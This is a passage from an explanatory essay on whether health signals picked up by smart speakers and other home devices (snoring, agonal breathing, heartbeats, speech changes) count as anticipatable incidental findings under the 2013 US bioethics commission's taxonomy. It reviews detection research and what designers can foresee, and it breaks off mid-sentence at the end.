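# Whether foreseeable detections by home assistants can count as incidental findings

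## The commission's five kinds of finding

An incidental finding is a result outside the purpose of the test that produced it. The term comes from medicine. For example, a radiologist scanning a patient's colon might see a mass on the kidney, or a researcher using brain scans to study memory might notice a tumour in a volunteer who felt well. Whoever has the result must then decide what to do with it.

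An ambient home assistant is a device or system with a microphone, camera or other sensor that runs continuously in a home and serves the people living there. A microphone that stays on all day so that people can ask for music also picks up coughing and the thud of a fall, and its designers know that it will. *Anticipate and Communicate* (2013), a report by the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, sorts the results of medical tests into five kinds, which are one way to categorize what a home assistant detects.

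The commission began with the cases of two women. The first, a medical student, had taken part in a brain-imaging study when the researcher saw a worrying mass. She went to hospital, was treated successfully and credits the finding with saving her life. The second collapsed from over-hydration during a marathon, and the emergency team found a small brain tumour. She and her doctors chose to monitor it. She had done so anxiously for almost ten years, though the tumour may never affect her health.

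Neither story is unusual. By the commission's figures, doctors find something incidental in an estimated 30 to 35 percent of abdominal CT scans (computed tomography, which builds an image from X-rays taken at several angles). *Incidental findings in population imaging revisited* (Bunnik and Vernooij, 2016) reports clinically significant findings in about 2.7 percent of healthy volunteers who had brain scans.

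### What the term meant before 2013

Everyone roughly agreed that an incidental finding falls outside the purpose of the test, but they disagreed about whether it must also be unexpected.

The commission tabulated six definitions then in use, and two of them, both written for genetic research, are nearly identical. Each covers findings about a research participant that have potential health or reproductive importance and that turn up during a study but outside its aims. The Public Population Project in Genomics, an international research consortium, also requires the findings to be "unforeseen", while *Managing Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research* (Nelson, Lawrenz and Wolf, 2008) does not. This matters when a researcher has already come across a certain kind of result several times and expects to see it again. The next such result is still incidental under the 2008 definition,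 but it is hard to see how it could be under the consortium's.

The omission was deliberate. In the same journal symposium, Parker's *The Future of Incidental Findings* (2008) explained that if incidental findings are unexpected by definition, it makes no sense to tell investigators to plan for them. Defining the term by the study's aims removes the contradiction. Ordinary usage never settled on either definition, though. *A Systematic Review of the Management of Incidental Findings in Genomic Research* lists the descriptions given by researchers, patients, geneticists and ethics board members. Some described incidental findings as unexpected results and others as findings beyond the study's aims, with no significant difference by professional background.

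Of the six definitions, only the one from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics applied "incidental findings" to the results of a deliberate search. In 2013 the College recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genome for any clinical reason also check a fixed list of 57 genes, later 56, for harmful variants. *Mandatory Extended Searches in All Genome Sequencing*, a critique of the policy, contrasts this search with the case of a radiologist who happens to notice a chest mass on an abdominal scan.

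### The classification

So by 2013 a single term covered surprises, by-products that everyone in the field knew about, and the results of systematic searches. The commission separated these, drawing in part on a presentation by Erik Parens of the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute. Its examples appear here in full because later arguments rely on them.

| Kind of finding | What happens | The commission's example |
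|---|---|---|
| Primary | The practitioner aims to discover A and gets a result about A | A test of a child's immunity to chickenpox, done before vaccination because nobody knows the child's vaccine history |
| Incidental, anticipatable | The practitioner aims to discover A but learns B, a known possible result of the test at the time | Learning that a living kidney donor and the intended recipient, who believe they are biologically related, are not (misattributed paternity) |
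| Incidental, unanticipatable | The practitioner aims to discover A but learns C, which nobody at the time knew the test could show | A consumer genetics company identifies a health risk from a genetic link that scientists had not yet discovered when the customer sent in the sample |
| Secondary | The practitioner aims to discover A and also actively looks for D, on expert recommendation | Laboratories sequencing a genome for any clinical purpose also look for variants behind 24 traits, as the college of medical genetics recommends |
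| Discovery | The practitioner aims to discover A through Z with a test designed to detect a broad range of things | A "wellness scan", a CT scan of the whole body meant to reveal any abnormality |

Primary, secondary and discovery findings are all things somebody was looking for, unlike the two incidental kinds. The first three can be called sought findings, though the commission did not use that label.

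The commission called a finding "anticipatable" if practitioners know it can occur, even if it is uncommon or improbable. A kidney mass on a colon scan qualifies because the scan also shows the kidney. Since practitioners can foresee such findings, the commission held that they should plan for them as far as possible, though planning for a finding is separate from promising to disclose it. For unanticipatable findings, it asked only for an appropriate response when one arises and, in research, a general process set up beforehand.

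The secondary category requires expert recommendation less strictly than the table suggests. In its executive summary, the commission defined a secondary finding as one that a practitioner actively seeks even though it is not the primary target. It gave the example of a research team that looks for a particular genetic variant because a community advisory board suggested it. The definition depends mainly on the active search, which is usually prompted by an expert panel.

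Others adopted parts of this vocabulary. Roche and Berg (2015), in *Incidental Findings with Genomic Testing*, reported that geneticists now preferred "secondary" for results that someone deliberately seeks, and traced the preference to the commission. *For IRB Members* (2016), a primer for research ethics boards, repeats the division of incidental findings into anticipatable and unanticipatable. But usage still varies. *Incidental Findings in Study Participants* (2022) separates the terms by how closely a result is linked to the research and does not mention whether anyone was looking for it.

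### Why the commission split the term

The commission's main case was misattributed paternity, where the man a family takes to be a child's father is not the biological father. Blood typing and genetic tests on relatives can reveal this when nobody has asked about it. The commission wrote that "it would be disingenuous to call this finding unanticipated", and in the same sentence counted it among the findings that people ordinarily call incidental.

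Parker had used the word "disingenuous" in the same way five years earlier, and the commission cited her here. She called misattributed parentage the "poster-child" case in the literature. Genetics clinics had met it often enough to have policies for it, so they could hardly claim that it surprised them. Before the test, counsellors would typically raise the possibility and state, or negotiate, whether they would tell anyone and whom.

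It is uncertain how common misattributed paternity is. The commission called it "relatively common" and cited papers from 1991 and 2002. The 2002 paper gives estimates from 1 to 20 percent of the general population, and the 1991 paper reports that reliable figures were scarce. This uncertainty weakens the commission's argument that some findings are so likely that nobody can honestly call them unanticipated. But its definition requires only that practitioners know a finding is possible, so misattributed paternity would still be anticipatable at 1 percent.

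*So rare we need to hunt for them*, a 2015 paper on genetic research, excludes misattributed paternity from its definition of incidental findings, on the grounds that it has no health or reproductive impact by itself and that researchers would mostly find it only by searching for it. The second reason fits genome sequencing quite well, because a laboratory has to decide what to look for in the data, but it fits the commission's kidney donors less well, since a mismatch between supposed relatives can show up in the ordinary results of compatibility testing.

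### Two separate tests: aim and knowledge

Two questions underlie the five kinds of finding. The first is whether the tester set out to obtain this sort of result. The second is whether people knew at the time that the test could produce it.

Whether a finding is sought or incidental depends on the aim. Knowledge matters only for incidental findings, which it divides into anticipatable and unanticipatable. If a whole-body scan showed a condition that no radiologist had ever seen on a scan, the result would still be a discovery finding, because the scan was meant to reveal anything abnormal.

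On the commission's definitions, therefore, foreseeing a result does not make it a sought one. A transplant team that has found misattributed paternity before, and fully expects to find it again, still makes an incidental finding each time it does. If the commission had thought foresight was enough, it would have had to put its own leading example in a different row of the table.

Both questions are harder to apply than they look. The commission judged knowledge by the state of science at the time of the test, so what the person being tested knows is irrelevant. Parker pointed out how much professional and patient knowledge can differ. Ophthalmologists know that a routine eye examination sometimes reveals a risk of disease elsewhere in the body, but a patient who comes in with an irritated eye generally has no idea, so a result that is anticipatable for the profession can come as a shock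 to the patient.

A company can also foresee that something new will come up without foreseeing what. 23andMe, a consumer genetics company, started with 13 reports on diseases and traits and offered more than 240 by 2013. As new genetic links appeared, it went back over old customers' data. The commission counted a link as unanticipatable for a customer if it was discovered after they had sent in their sample. Yet the company had a plan for telling customers about such links, so it evidently expected some.

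Aim is even more awkward, because the commission judged it differently from one example to the next. In one, a doctor orders a standard panel of 14 blood tests to check a patient's kidneys, and the panel shows a liver problem. The panel is designed to measure liver function, but the commission still called the result incidental, so it was judging aim by the doctor's purpose. It judged the wellness scan by the breadth of the product, because a scan that targets everything technically has no incidental findings. It judged 23andMe's results by what the company had offered. Most were discovery findings because they fell within the range that customers had paid for, but a mismatch between a customer's chromosomal sex and reported sex was an anticipatable incidental finding because the terms of service didn't list it. The commission's taxonomy has no rule for choosing between the person's purpose,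 the test's design and the terms of sale when they conflict.

Bunnik and Vernooij went further and questioned whether findings in imaging research are accidental at all. Researchers choose the scan settings, who looks at the images, whether that person checks for abnormalities or only for picture quality, and how long they get, which may be a few seconds or several minutes. These choices affect how many abnormalities come to light, so Bunnik and Vernooij argue that researchers create incidental findings, knowingly or not, and should take responsibility for doing so. This is a strong point about responsibility, but it does not quite show that such findings are sought, because people can cause a result and be responsible for it without aiming at it. It does make "we weren't looking for that" a weaker excuse when the people saying it decided how to look.

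### The question for home devices

Designers of an ambient home assistant may know before they sell it that its sensors will pick up signs of illness or danger in the people around it. If so, the results are not unanticipatable. They may be anticipatable incidental findings, like the mass on the kidney, or they may be sought findings, because a designer who knows that a signal will arrive and builds software to recognise it has in effect started to look for it. The classification affects what designers should plan for and what the people in the home should be told, and agree to, before anyone switches the device on.

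The commission did not consider such devices. It wrote about clinics, research and tests sold directly to consumers, and it examined genetic sequencing, the testing of specimens such as blood, and imaging. But it intended its analysis to apply more widely, and said that new situations would arise "that we do not yet imagine". One of its consumer examples is already fairly close to a household product. Some companies sell ultrasound pictures of a fetus as keepsakes and generally state that they do not intend to provide medical information, but the pictures can still show fetal anomalies, typically with no physician on site to explain them. Despite these disclaimers, the commission treated such results as something that needs managing.

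The commission was an advisory panel to the President that existed from 2009 to 2017. Its scheme is not law, and its 17 recommendations do not bind companies or doctors. Where it thought consumer testing might need binding rules, it could only urge federal agencies and state governments to consider making them.

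## How a home device turns sound and images into a finding

Suppose a couple buys a smart speaker to play music and answer questions, and puts it in their bedroom. One of them sets it up and keeps the account password. Their child and a lodger have their own rooms but sometimes come close enough for the microphone to pick them up. At night it picks up one of the adults snoring loudly, with long pauses.

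Snoring interrupted by pauses is a possible sign of obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which the upper airway repeatedly narrows or closes during sleep. Loud snoring is its most common symptom, according to *Sleep Sound Event Detection Powered by Learnable Multi-Resolution Adaptive Line Enhancer* (2026). The pauses may be interruptions in breathing. The review *Advancements in Obstructive Sleep Apnea Diagnosis and Screening Through Artificial Intelligence* notes that microphones can also pick up the gasp when breathing resumes.

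Doctors grade obstructive sleep apnoea by the apnoea-hypopnoea index, the number of times per hour of sleep that breathing stops or partly stops. The usual cut-offs are 5 events an hour for mild apnoea, 15 for moderate and 30 for severe. The standard test is a night in a sleep laboratory, typically with more than 12 sensors. About 16 percent of adults have the disorder, according to *Estimating Respiratory Effort from Nocturnal Breathing Sounds for Obstructive Sleep Apnoea Screening* (Xu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), and a large share of them have no diagnosis or treatment.

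The couple did not buy the speaker to find out about any of this, and they couldn't learn it from the microphone alone. The microphone converts changes in air pressure into a stream of numbers, and software has to mark which stretches are snoring rather than a passing lorry. The software's output is a detection. It becomes a finding when a person or another piece of software draws a conclusion from it about a particular person's health or safety, for example that one of these two adults may have sleep apnoea.

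### From the microphone to a label

The speaker's microphones sample sound thousands of times a second. The device typically holds the last few seconds in a small memory called a buffer, where new sound keeps overwriting the old. Everything audible in the room passes through the buffer, including the child's voice, but nobody can learn anything from it without tampering with the device.

A small program on the device checks the buffer for the wake word, the phrase (such as "Alexa") that starts a request. If the program doesn't detect it, new sound overwrites the old. If it does, a typical smart speaker starts recording and usually sends the recording to the company's servers, where larger programs transcribe it and work out a reply.

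Some health information can leave the bedroom at this point. By default, an Amazon Alexa device saves people's requests to the cloud, along with their tone of voice, any background noise and whatever they say after switching it on by accident. Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, point out that anyone with the account password, such as a grandchild or a person who helps with the technology, can reach these recordings. If one partner asks for the time at three in the morning, the other's snoring may end up in the account. No software has labelled the snoring yet, so it is still only background noise.

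To detect snoring all night, the device needs another program that runs without a wake word. In *Smart Speakers*, Sunshine (2022) says such programs are like the wake-word detector, except that they respond to certain sounds instead of a certain phrase.

Chan, Rea and colleagues (2019), in *Contactless cardiac arrest detection using smart devices*, describe one in detail. Working at the University of Washington, they built a detector for agonal breathing, a kind of gasping that occurs in about half of the cardiac arrests that people report to US emergency lines. It works as follows:

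1. The software cuts the sound into segments of 2.5 seconds.
2. It turns each segment into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time.
3. A Google sound model reduces the spectrogram to a shorter list of numbers.
4. A classifier, trained on examples of agonal breathing and of other bedroom sounds, uses those numbers to estimate the probability that the segment contains an agonal breath.
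5. A filter checks whether the positive segments arrive at the rate of agonal breathing, which is three to six breaths a minute.

Classifying a segment takes 58 milliseconds with a smart speaker, fast enough to classify sound as it arrives. The designer has to choose a threshold, the probability above which a segment counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more real cases but causes more false alarms.

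A classifier like this can give only the labels that its designers trained it to give. If they trained it to separate snoring from everything else, it cannot report a cough. A general model, meaning an AI model that interprets speech, sound or images of any kind, has no fixed list of labels, and its operator can tell it in words what to look for. *Cog-TiPRO* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used general language models to summarise signs of cognitive decline from transcripts of Alexa commands, giving them written instructions with a few examples instead of training them for the task. Large models often run on servers outside the home, and the company running the model then receives the sound or a transcript.

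Images go through similar steps. A video frame starts as a grid of colour values. Software finds a person in it, follows their posture across frames and labels a sudden drop to the floor as a fall. An adult dropping down to play with a child can look much the same. A general model could instead describe the scene in a sentence, which might mention something nobody asked about, such as the pill bottles on the table.

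### From a label to a finding

*Sleep Sound Event Detection* treats separating snores from other sounds as an initial step in the analysis. A second stage is needed before a log of snoring can indicate anything about apnoea.

Xu and colleagues built a system for this second stage. Its software examines the night's data in 30-second windows that start every 10 seconds, and marks those that seem to contain an apnoea or hypopnoea. It merges neighbouring marked windows into single events, then divides the number of events by the hours of sleep to estimate the apnoea-hypopnoea index, which it can compare with the cut-offs. The bedroom speaker would need to do all of this, and would also need a way to determine how long the person slept.

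The device would also need to identify who was snoring. Fraser and Komeili (2021), in *Measuring Cognitive Status from Speech in a Smart Home Environment*, list speaker identification among the technical challenges of home sensing, even when people are talking. With two adults in the room, a carelessly designed device could attribute one partner's breathing to the other, or combine their breathing events and report a disorder more severe than either has.

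Once the device has assigned a label, the designer can have it delete the label, store it, store the sound as well, or alert someone. Chan and colleagues wanted their detector to run entirely on the device and store nothing. It would sound an alarm and give people a chance to cancel before it contacted the emergency services. *AI Caretaker* (Dhingra and Nichols, 2026) describes a tabletop prototype for dementia care that listens continuously, sorts speech into daily activity, medication, emergency or casual conversation, and logs its detections in a database. Sunshine proposes that a device for people with asthma ignore conversations but document an increase in coughing at night.

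The log can still be harmful after the audio is deleted, because a list of times marked "snoring" shows the nights and times when someone was asleep in that room.

| Step | What remains afterwards | Where it usually happens | Who could learn of the snoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone and buffer | A few seconds of sound, soon overwritten | On the device | Nobody, without tampering |
| Wake-word detector | Nothing, unless the phrase matches | On the device | Nobody |
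| Recording of a request | Audio and transcript, with background noise | On the company's servers | The company and anyone with the account password |
| Sound classifier or general model | A label and a probability, sometimes the audio | On the device or on servers | The company, if the software runs on its servers |
| Count over the whole night | An estimated apnoea-hypopnoea index | On the device or on servers | Anyone who can open the log |
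| Alert | A message, and often a record of it | On the speaker or a phone | Whoever receives the message or is within earshot |

The lodger and the child are bystanders, people the device senses but who did not buy it or set it up. They appear in the first row of the table whenever they are near the bedroom, and could appear in any other row. Sunshine raises the same problem. The person who signed up for monitoring has consented to it, but the device can capture signals from others nearby who have not.

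### Three routes to health information

Sunshine, an anaesthetist, divides the health uses of smart speakers into three groups. He is optimistic about the technology and holds shares in a company called Sound Life Sciences, but the division is useful because information reaches the device differently in each group.

The first route is conversation, in which people ask the speaker for a medication reminder or a laboratory result, or answer its questions. *Identification of Use Cases, Target Groups, and Motivations Around Adopting Smart Speakers*, a review, found uses ranging from hearing tests to companionship in pregnancy. The benefits are uneven, and *Smart Speakers for Health and Well-Being of Older Adults*, another review, found no significant improvement in how often people exercised or how varied their diet was.

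People mostly know what they are telling the device, but their speech carries other information too. Slow speech, long pauses and a narrow vocabulary can accompany cognitive decline. Fraser and Komeili observed that a virtual assistant already analyses every command to answer it, so extracting these features would take little extra processing.

The second route is passive recognition of sounds such as coughs, snores, wheezing or agonal breathing. The device picks up these sounds without any action from the user, whether or not anyone wants it to.

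The third route is active sensing, in which the device measures the body by sonar, radar or camera. With sonar, the speaker emits a tone that rises from 18 to 22 kilohertz, too high for most people to hear, and the microphones pick up the echo from a person's chest. Chest movement changes the echo's delay, and software converts these changes into a breathing rate. *Current and Future Perspective of Devices and Diagnostics for Opioid and OIRD*, a review of ways to detect overdoses, notes that this method needs only software, because phones and smart speakers already have the hardware. Cameras can detect falls or a decline in an older person's activity, and can measure breathing and heart rate.

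A bedroom speaker probably has the parts for sonar, but it won't measure chest movement until someone writes a program that plays the sonar tone. The microphone picks up snoring without such a program, though the device still needs software to recognise it. This difference doesn't settle whether either design amounts to looking for illness.

In practice, the manufacturer would probably develop the detection software. Sunshine complained in 2022 that outside developers could not use a smart speaker's camera or individual microphones in their own applications, although they could on a phone. Manufacturers had already begun to use this hardware to sense users. *Using smart speakers to contactlessly monitor heart rhythms* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google's Nest devices could work out a user's distance from the speaker by emitting inaudible sound.

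### Sleep apnoea from sound

Apnoea detection is the most developed area of research on passive sound. *Machine Listening for OSA Diagnosis* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) pooled 16 studies that compared software with a conventional sleep test, covering 41 models and 2,370 people in the test groups. The software correctly identified 90.3 percent of people with the disorder (sensitivity) and 86.7 percent of people without it (specificity).

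These are good figures for software that works from sound alone, but most of the people studied were already suspected of having apnoea. Thirteen of the 16 studies recruited from hospital sleep clinics, and only four recorded in people's homes. The software was also more sensitive in groups where apnoea was common, so it might miss a larger share of cases among ordinary people who buy a speaker.

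Xu and colleagues tested their system in conditions closer to the example. They placed smartphones near the beds of 103 people at home and recorded 157 nights, while a portable sleep-testing device took the reference measurements. The system based its estimates only on sound.

| Cut-off (events per hour) | Nights at or above the cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mild or worse) | 141 of 157 | 88% | 69% |
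| 15 (moderate or worse) | 82 of 157 | 83% | 78% |
| 30 (severe) | 37 of 157 | 78% | 93% |

At the lowest cut-off, the software had a specificity of 69 percent, meaning it wrongly flagged about 5 of the 16 nights without apnoea. Sixteen nights are too few to give a reliable rate. Because 90 percent of all the nights had at least mild apnoea, the results also cannot show how well the system would work in a typical household, where most people do not have apnoea. In a healthier population, a larger share of alarms are false, which is why Sunshine advises against using such devices to screen people without symptoms.

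The two papers differ on whether detection is harder in homes. Tan and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between home and controlled recordings, but their comparison included four home studies, one of which attached the microphone to the participant's body, so it could easily have missed a difference. Xu and colleagues cite a later study using smartphones at home that had markedly lower accuracy than an earlier hospital study using microphones at the throat. They also cite a simulation in which air conditioning and human voices interfered with detection. Detection is likely to be harder in a bedroom with two sleepers and a music speaker than in most of the settings in either paper.

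The American company Bodymatter already makes a consumer phone app, SleepWatch, that detects snoring. It trained the detector on more than 60,000 sounds. *Accuracy of Smartphone-Mediated Snore Detection in a Simulated Real-World Setting* (Brown, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the company's own researchers on 36 simulated recordings derived from 18 people. People install SleepWatch to monitor their sleep, whereas the couple in the example only wanted music and answers to questions.

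### Cardiac arrest and heart rhythm

Chan and colleagues took 236 clips of agonal breathing from 162 emergency calls in the Seattle area, because cardiac arrests in bedrooms are rare and nobody can stage them. They played the clips aloud at distances of up to 6 metres, with various background noises, and recorded them again on an Amazon Alexa device and two phones. This gave them 7,316 examples. For contrast, they used household noise and recordings of 12 patients in a sleep laboratory, who made several sounds that resemble agonal breathing.

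The classifier reached 97.2 percent sensitivity and 99.5 percent specificity. The researchers then ran it on long recordings of people who were only sleeping, so any detection was a false positive.

| Setting | Length of recording | False positives without the filter | After two breaths 10 to 20 seconds apart | After a third breath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep laboratory | 82 hours | 170 of 117,985 segments | About 1 | 0 |
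| 35 home bedrooms | 164 hours | 515 of 236,666 segments | About 3 | 0 |

Most of the reduction in false alarms came from the filter. But 164 hours is only about three weeks of nights in a single bedroom, and the classifier had already trained on five minutes of sound from each person in the home test. A product would have to work in many more bedrooms without first training on sound from the people in them.

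A speaker's own playback can interfere with detection. When the device was loudly playing a podcast, a sleep soundscape or white noise, it detected fewer than 5 percent of the agonal breaths. Software that subtracted the device's own output raised detection to almost 99 percent. The system could therefore recognise recordings of agonal breathing under good conditions, but it was never tested during a real cardiac arrest in a home.

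The researchers acknowledged this and said the detector would miss any arrest without agonal breathing. *Smartwatch based automatic detection of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, the protocol for a project that measures blood flow at the wrist, makes the same criticism and adds that the study did not include automatic alerts. *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, by van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues, has since reported a single arrest detected from a watch's sensor signals. They call for real-time tests in larger groups.

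Wang and colleagues, also at the University of Washington, used sonar to time individual heartbeats. This is much harder than measuring breathing, because a heartbeat moves the surface of the body by less than a millimetre, much less than breathing does. Their software combines the signals from several microphones to suppress the signal from breathing, and discards echoes from more than a metre away.

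Researchers tested a prototype speaker on 26 healthy volunteers and 24 hospital patients with heart conditions. Compared with a wearable monitor, the speaker's median error in measuring the interval between heartbeats was 28 milliseconds for the volunteers and 30 for the patients. Its accuracy was about the same for six patients with an irregular rhythm, and the researchers thought the errors were too small to interfere with recognising atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. They did not report how often the speaker would miss atrial fibrillation or raise a false alarm.

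The participants sat upright and still for a minute at a time, mostly about half a metre from the speaker. In the hospital, staff turned off televisions and asked visitors to sit at least 2 metres away. The error was high when the speaker faced a person's back. These conditions are very different from two people turning over in bed, so the study does not show that a bedside speaker could do the same overnight.

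### Cognitive decline from voice commands

Early studies of speech and dementia mostly used interviews and set tasks. In 2021, Fraser and Komeili reviewed laboratory work in which software was 81 percent accurate at distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from others. They also described a project that put computers in the homes of 265 older people, who had regular webcam conversations with research assistants. One analysis of these conversations identified mild cognitive impairment, a decline that can precede dementia, with 84 percent accuracy. But these planned conversations differ from everyday requests to a smart speaker, such as asking for the weather.

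Fraser and Komeili had the more basic worry that most studies took only one speech sample per person, so nobody knew whether the same software would give the same person the same result the next day.

Later work used commands to Alexa. In *Analyzing Multimodal Features of Spontaneous Voice Assistant Commands for Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 35 older adults read set commands aloud and make up their own from prompts such as "play music" in every session. Using the best result for each set of speech features, they reported an average accuracy in detecting impairment of 82 percent for the made-up commands and 78 percent for the read ones. Using the mean result for each set, the averages were 67 and 65 percent. Calling every session healthy would have been right about 60 percent of the time.

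In *Exploiting Longitudinal Speech Sessions via Voice Assistant Systems for Early Detection*, Qi, Shi and colleagues (2024) had Alexa ask participants 18 test questions every three months for 18 months. Adding a person's earlier sessions raised average accuracy from 65 to 78 percent for features based on the words, and from 62 to 72 percent for those based on the sound. This supports Fraser and Komeili's point that repeated recordings help because they show what is normal for each person.

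The two papers appear to describe the same 35 people, with the same average age, numbers of men and women, and 243 sessions. But Lin and colleagues report 15 impaired and 20 healthy participants at the start, while the other paper reports 20 impaired and 15 healthy. Both use the same cut-off on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test scored out of 30. If the group is the same, at least one count is wrong.

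In the *Cog-TiPRO* study, 15 older adults used Alexa in daily life at home for up to 18 months, each giving it about 47 commands a week. Amazon's portal stored the recordings and transcripts. The best version of the system combined GPT-4o-mini's summaries of the transcripts with voice features, and correctly classified people as impaired or unimpaired 73.8 percent of the time. Eight of the 15 were impaired, so calling everyone impaired would have scored 53 percent. The summaries alone scored about 53 or 54 percent. With so few people, one or two different classifications would change the result considerably, and the researchers call it a pilot study.

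These participants had agreed to take part in research on cognition and had separately consented to having their commands collected at home. But the commands were the kind anyone gives a speaker, and a company that stores such recordings already has the data needed for the same analysis.

It is less clear how much the company could learn about a particular customer. In *Speech rate as a biomarker of cognitive impairment in technology‐directed tasks*, Cohn, Weakley and Lanzi (2025) measured how fast 89 people aged 65 to 94 read commands to Alexa. People with lower cognitive scores spoke more slowly on average, but the speeds of healthy people, people with mild impairment and people with dementia overlapped, so a slow speaker could belong to any of the three groups.

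## What designers can know in advance

Anyone designing a bedroom speaker can read the published work on snoring, agonal breathing and slow speech, and so can know before the first sale that the microphone will sometimes pick up a sign of illness. The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues uses this kind of knowledge to separate anticipatable incidental findings from unanticipatable ones. It is less clear how much a designer has to know for a finding to be anticipatable, and whether other people's knowledge counts.

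### Possible, likely and routine

For the commission, a finding only has to be a known possibility to count as anticipatable. The commission also held that researchers have a duty to anticipate the findings associated with their methods, whether common or rare.

A detection can be foreseeable even if it is rare, whereas saying that a device "routinely" picks up signs of illness implies that detections happen often, or at least regularly. A speaker that picks up a cardiac arrest in one home out of ten thousand meets the definition of foreseeable, so a company cannot argue that a detection was too rare to foresee.

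A finding can be very common and still be incidental. The commission estimated that 30 to 35 percent of abdominal CT scans produce incidental findings. It supported this estimate with two studies of trauma patients, in one of which 43 percent of patients had at least one incidental finding, so neither figure necessarily applies to everyone who has an abdominal scan. But *Incidental Findings on CT Scans in the Emergency Department* (the emergency department study) cites a rate of up to 45 percent in patients with renal colic, the pain usually caused by kidney stones.

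Other studies give similar or higher rates. *High rates of clinically relevant incidental findings by total-body CT scanning* reports incidental findings in 43 percent of trauma patients given whole-body scans, and cites earlier studies with rates of 45 to 53 percent. Kaya, Senol and colleagues (2022), in *Incidental Findings on Computerized Tomography Images of Trauma Cases*, counted scans instead of patients and found that 50.2 percent of 2,385 scans showed an incidental finding.

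According to the commission, doctors who scan the abdomens of trauma patients are more likely to find something incidental than evidence of injury. A result can therefore be incidental even if it is more common than the injuries the doctor ordered the scan to find.

How often such findings turn up depends on who has the test and how closely anyone looks at the results. For *Ethical framework for the detection, management and communication of incidental findings* (2017), Bunnik, van Bodegom and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the Netherlands, many of them imaging researchers. One interviewee, whose centre mostly scans young volunteers, put the frequency at "one case in five years, or something". A manager at another centre, which scans about 3,000 people a year, recalled only a few cases in twelve years. At the 2.7 percent rate estimated for brain scans of healthy volunteers, 3,000 scans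 would produce about 80 clinically significant findings a year.

Bunnik and colleagues attribute part of this difference to age. But some centres also discouraged their researchers from looking for abnormalities, which would keep the count low whatever the scans contained. Similarly, a speaker company that has never checked for agonal breathing may sincerely believe that its devices never pick it up. The finding would still be anticipatable, because the definition doesn't require anyone to have counted cases.

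### Whose knowledge counts

The commission's standard, the state of science at the time, refers to the field's knowledge, not any one person's. The commission expected researchers to know what incidental findings their methods produce, even outside their own expertise, and suggested adding specialists to the team if necessary. It also said that researchers should not design studies specifically to avoid discovering such findings, and that they need sound reasons for having non-experts, such as graduate students, read the scans.

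"The field" is harder to define for a home device than for a CT scan. Radiologists share a literature, and the American College of Radiology publishes guidelines on managing incidental findings in abdominal scans. For a speaker, engineers know what the microphone picks up, and doctors know what the sound could mean. A finding might be foreseeable only to someone who knows both, and the commission did not say whether knowledge divided between two fields counts. It seems reasonable to treat a finding as foreseeable if a competent team with both kinds of expertise would have predicted it.

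Suppose a published paper links a pattern of night-time coughing to heart failure. The engineer who wrote the speaker's cough detector has not read it, but the company's medical adviser has. The finding is unanticipatable relative to what the engineer knows, but anticipatable relative to what the company or the field knows. If the adviser had not read the paper either, the finding would be anticipatable only relative to the field's knowledge, unless the company is also held responsible for what it should have known.

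US product safety law holds companies responsible for what they should have known. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Imputed knowledge* (2014), regulators treat a firm as having information once it reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to understand its significance. They also treat the firm as knowing what a reasonable person in its position would know, including what it would have learned by investigating complaints with due care. CustomsMobile's unofficial copy, *Imputed knowledge*, had the same wording in February 2026.

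The rule is about when a firm should have reported a problem with a product, so it applies to health findings only by analogy. But it deals with a problem in every large company, where the person who knows something is often not the person who decides. Without a rule like this, a company could keep a finding "unanticipatable" by never passing the medical adviser's reading on to the engineers.

Whether a finding is anticipatable still doesn't depend on what people in the home know, and even a warning may not prepare them. The commission described a 23andMe customer it called Jackie, who had signed up to learn about her risk of disease. She and her brother also opted in to a service that finds relatives, and learned that they shared only a quarter of their DNA, half as much as full siblings do. Their mother then admitted that Jackie was the child of an affair. The company had warned customers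 that this could happen. Jackie was still shocked, but the commission called the finding anticipatable.

### Expertise and the duty to disclose

Matsui, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic approach to the disclosure of genomic findings in clinical practice*, judge knowledge by what the person who makes the finding knows. Their framework helps doctors and researchers decide whether to tell someone about a genomic result. It grades the duty to disclose on five levels. The lowest is "need not be disclosed" and the highest is "had better be disclosed", which they unusually rank above "must be disclosed".

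The grade depends on the setting, whether the finder intended or could have anticipated the result, what anyone can do about it, and its medical importance. For example, some variants of the BRCA1 gene raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Finding such a variant falls in the highest category if it was the main purpose of a clinic's test, and in the middle category, "should be disclosed", if researchers came across it without looking.

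Matsui and colleagues reason that people who look for a result take on a commitment, which gives them a fairly strong duty to disclose what they find. People who could have anticipated a result but did not look for it have a weaker duty. A result cannot be anticipated if it lies outside the finder's expertise or would not be obvious given what the finder's scientific community knows. They conclude that the finder has no duty to disclose such a result.

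They cite the commission in support, but it did not go that far. It wanted researchers to respond appropriately to unanticipatable findings and to assess any that cause concern, consulting experts where necessary. If such a finding could save the life of a participant who had opted out of receiving incidental findings, the commission said the researcher should ask an ethics board whether and how to disclose it. This advice would make little sense if researchers had no duty simply because a finding was unanticipatable.

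The two positions are partly compatible, because an appropriate response need not include disclosure. For example, an expert might look at the result and decide that it means nothing. The positions conflict when the result is serious and treatable.

In that case the commission's position is more convincing. Foresight matters before a test, when people can still plan for the results. Once someone has to decide whether to disclose a result, the other person's need for it does not depend on whether anyone expected it. Failing to foresee a result can excuse the lack of a plan, but it is a poor reason to withhold the result.

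Tying the duty to expertise also gives companies a reason not to hire experts. A speaker company that employed only audio engineers would owe its customers less than a competitor that had hired a sleep doctor. Matsui and colleagues were writing for individual doctors and researchers, who cannot be experts in everything, whereas a company can choose whom to hire. In their own procedure, Matsui and colleagues also tell finders to get a specialist's opinion on results outside their expertise, which is hard to reconcile with having no duty when a result is unfamiliar.

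### A rare event in ten million homes

A company with many customers can be almost certain of something that each customer has little reason to expect. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe a real product. Suppose that:

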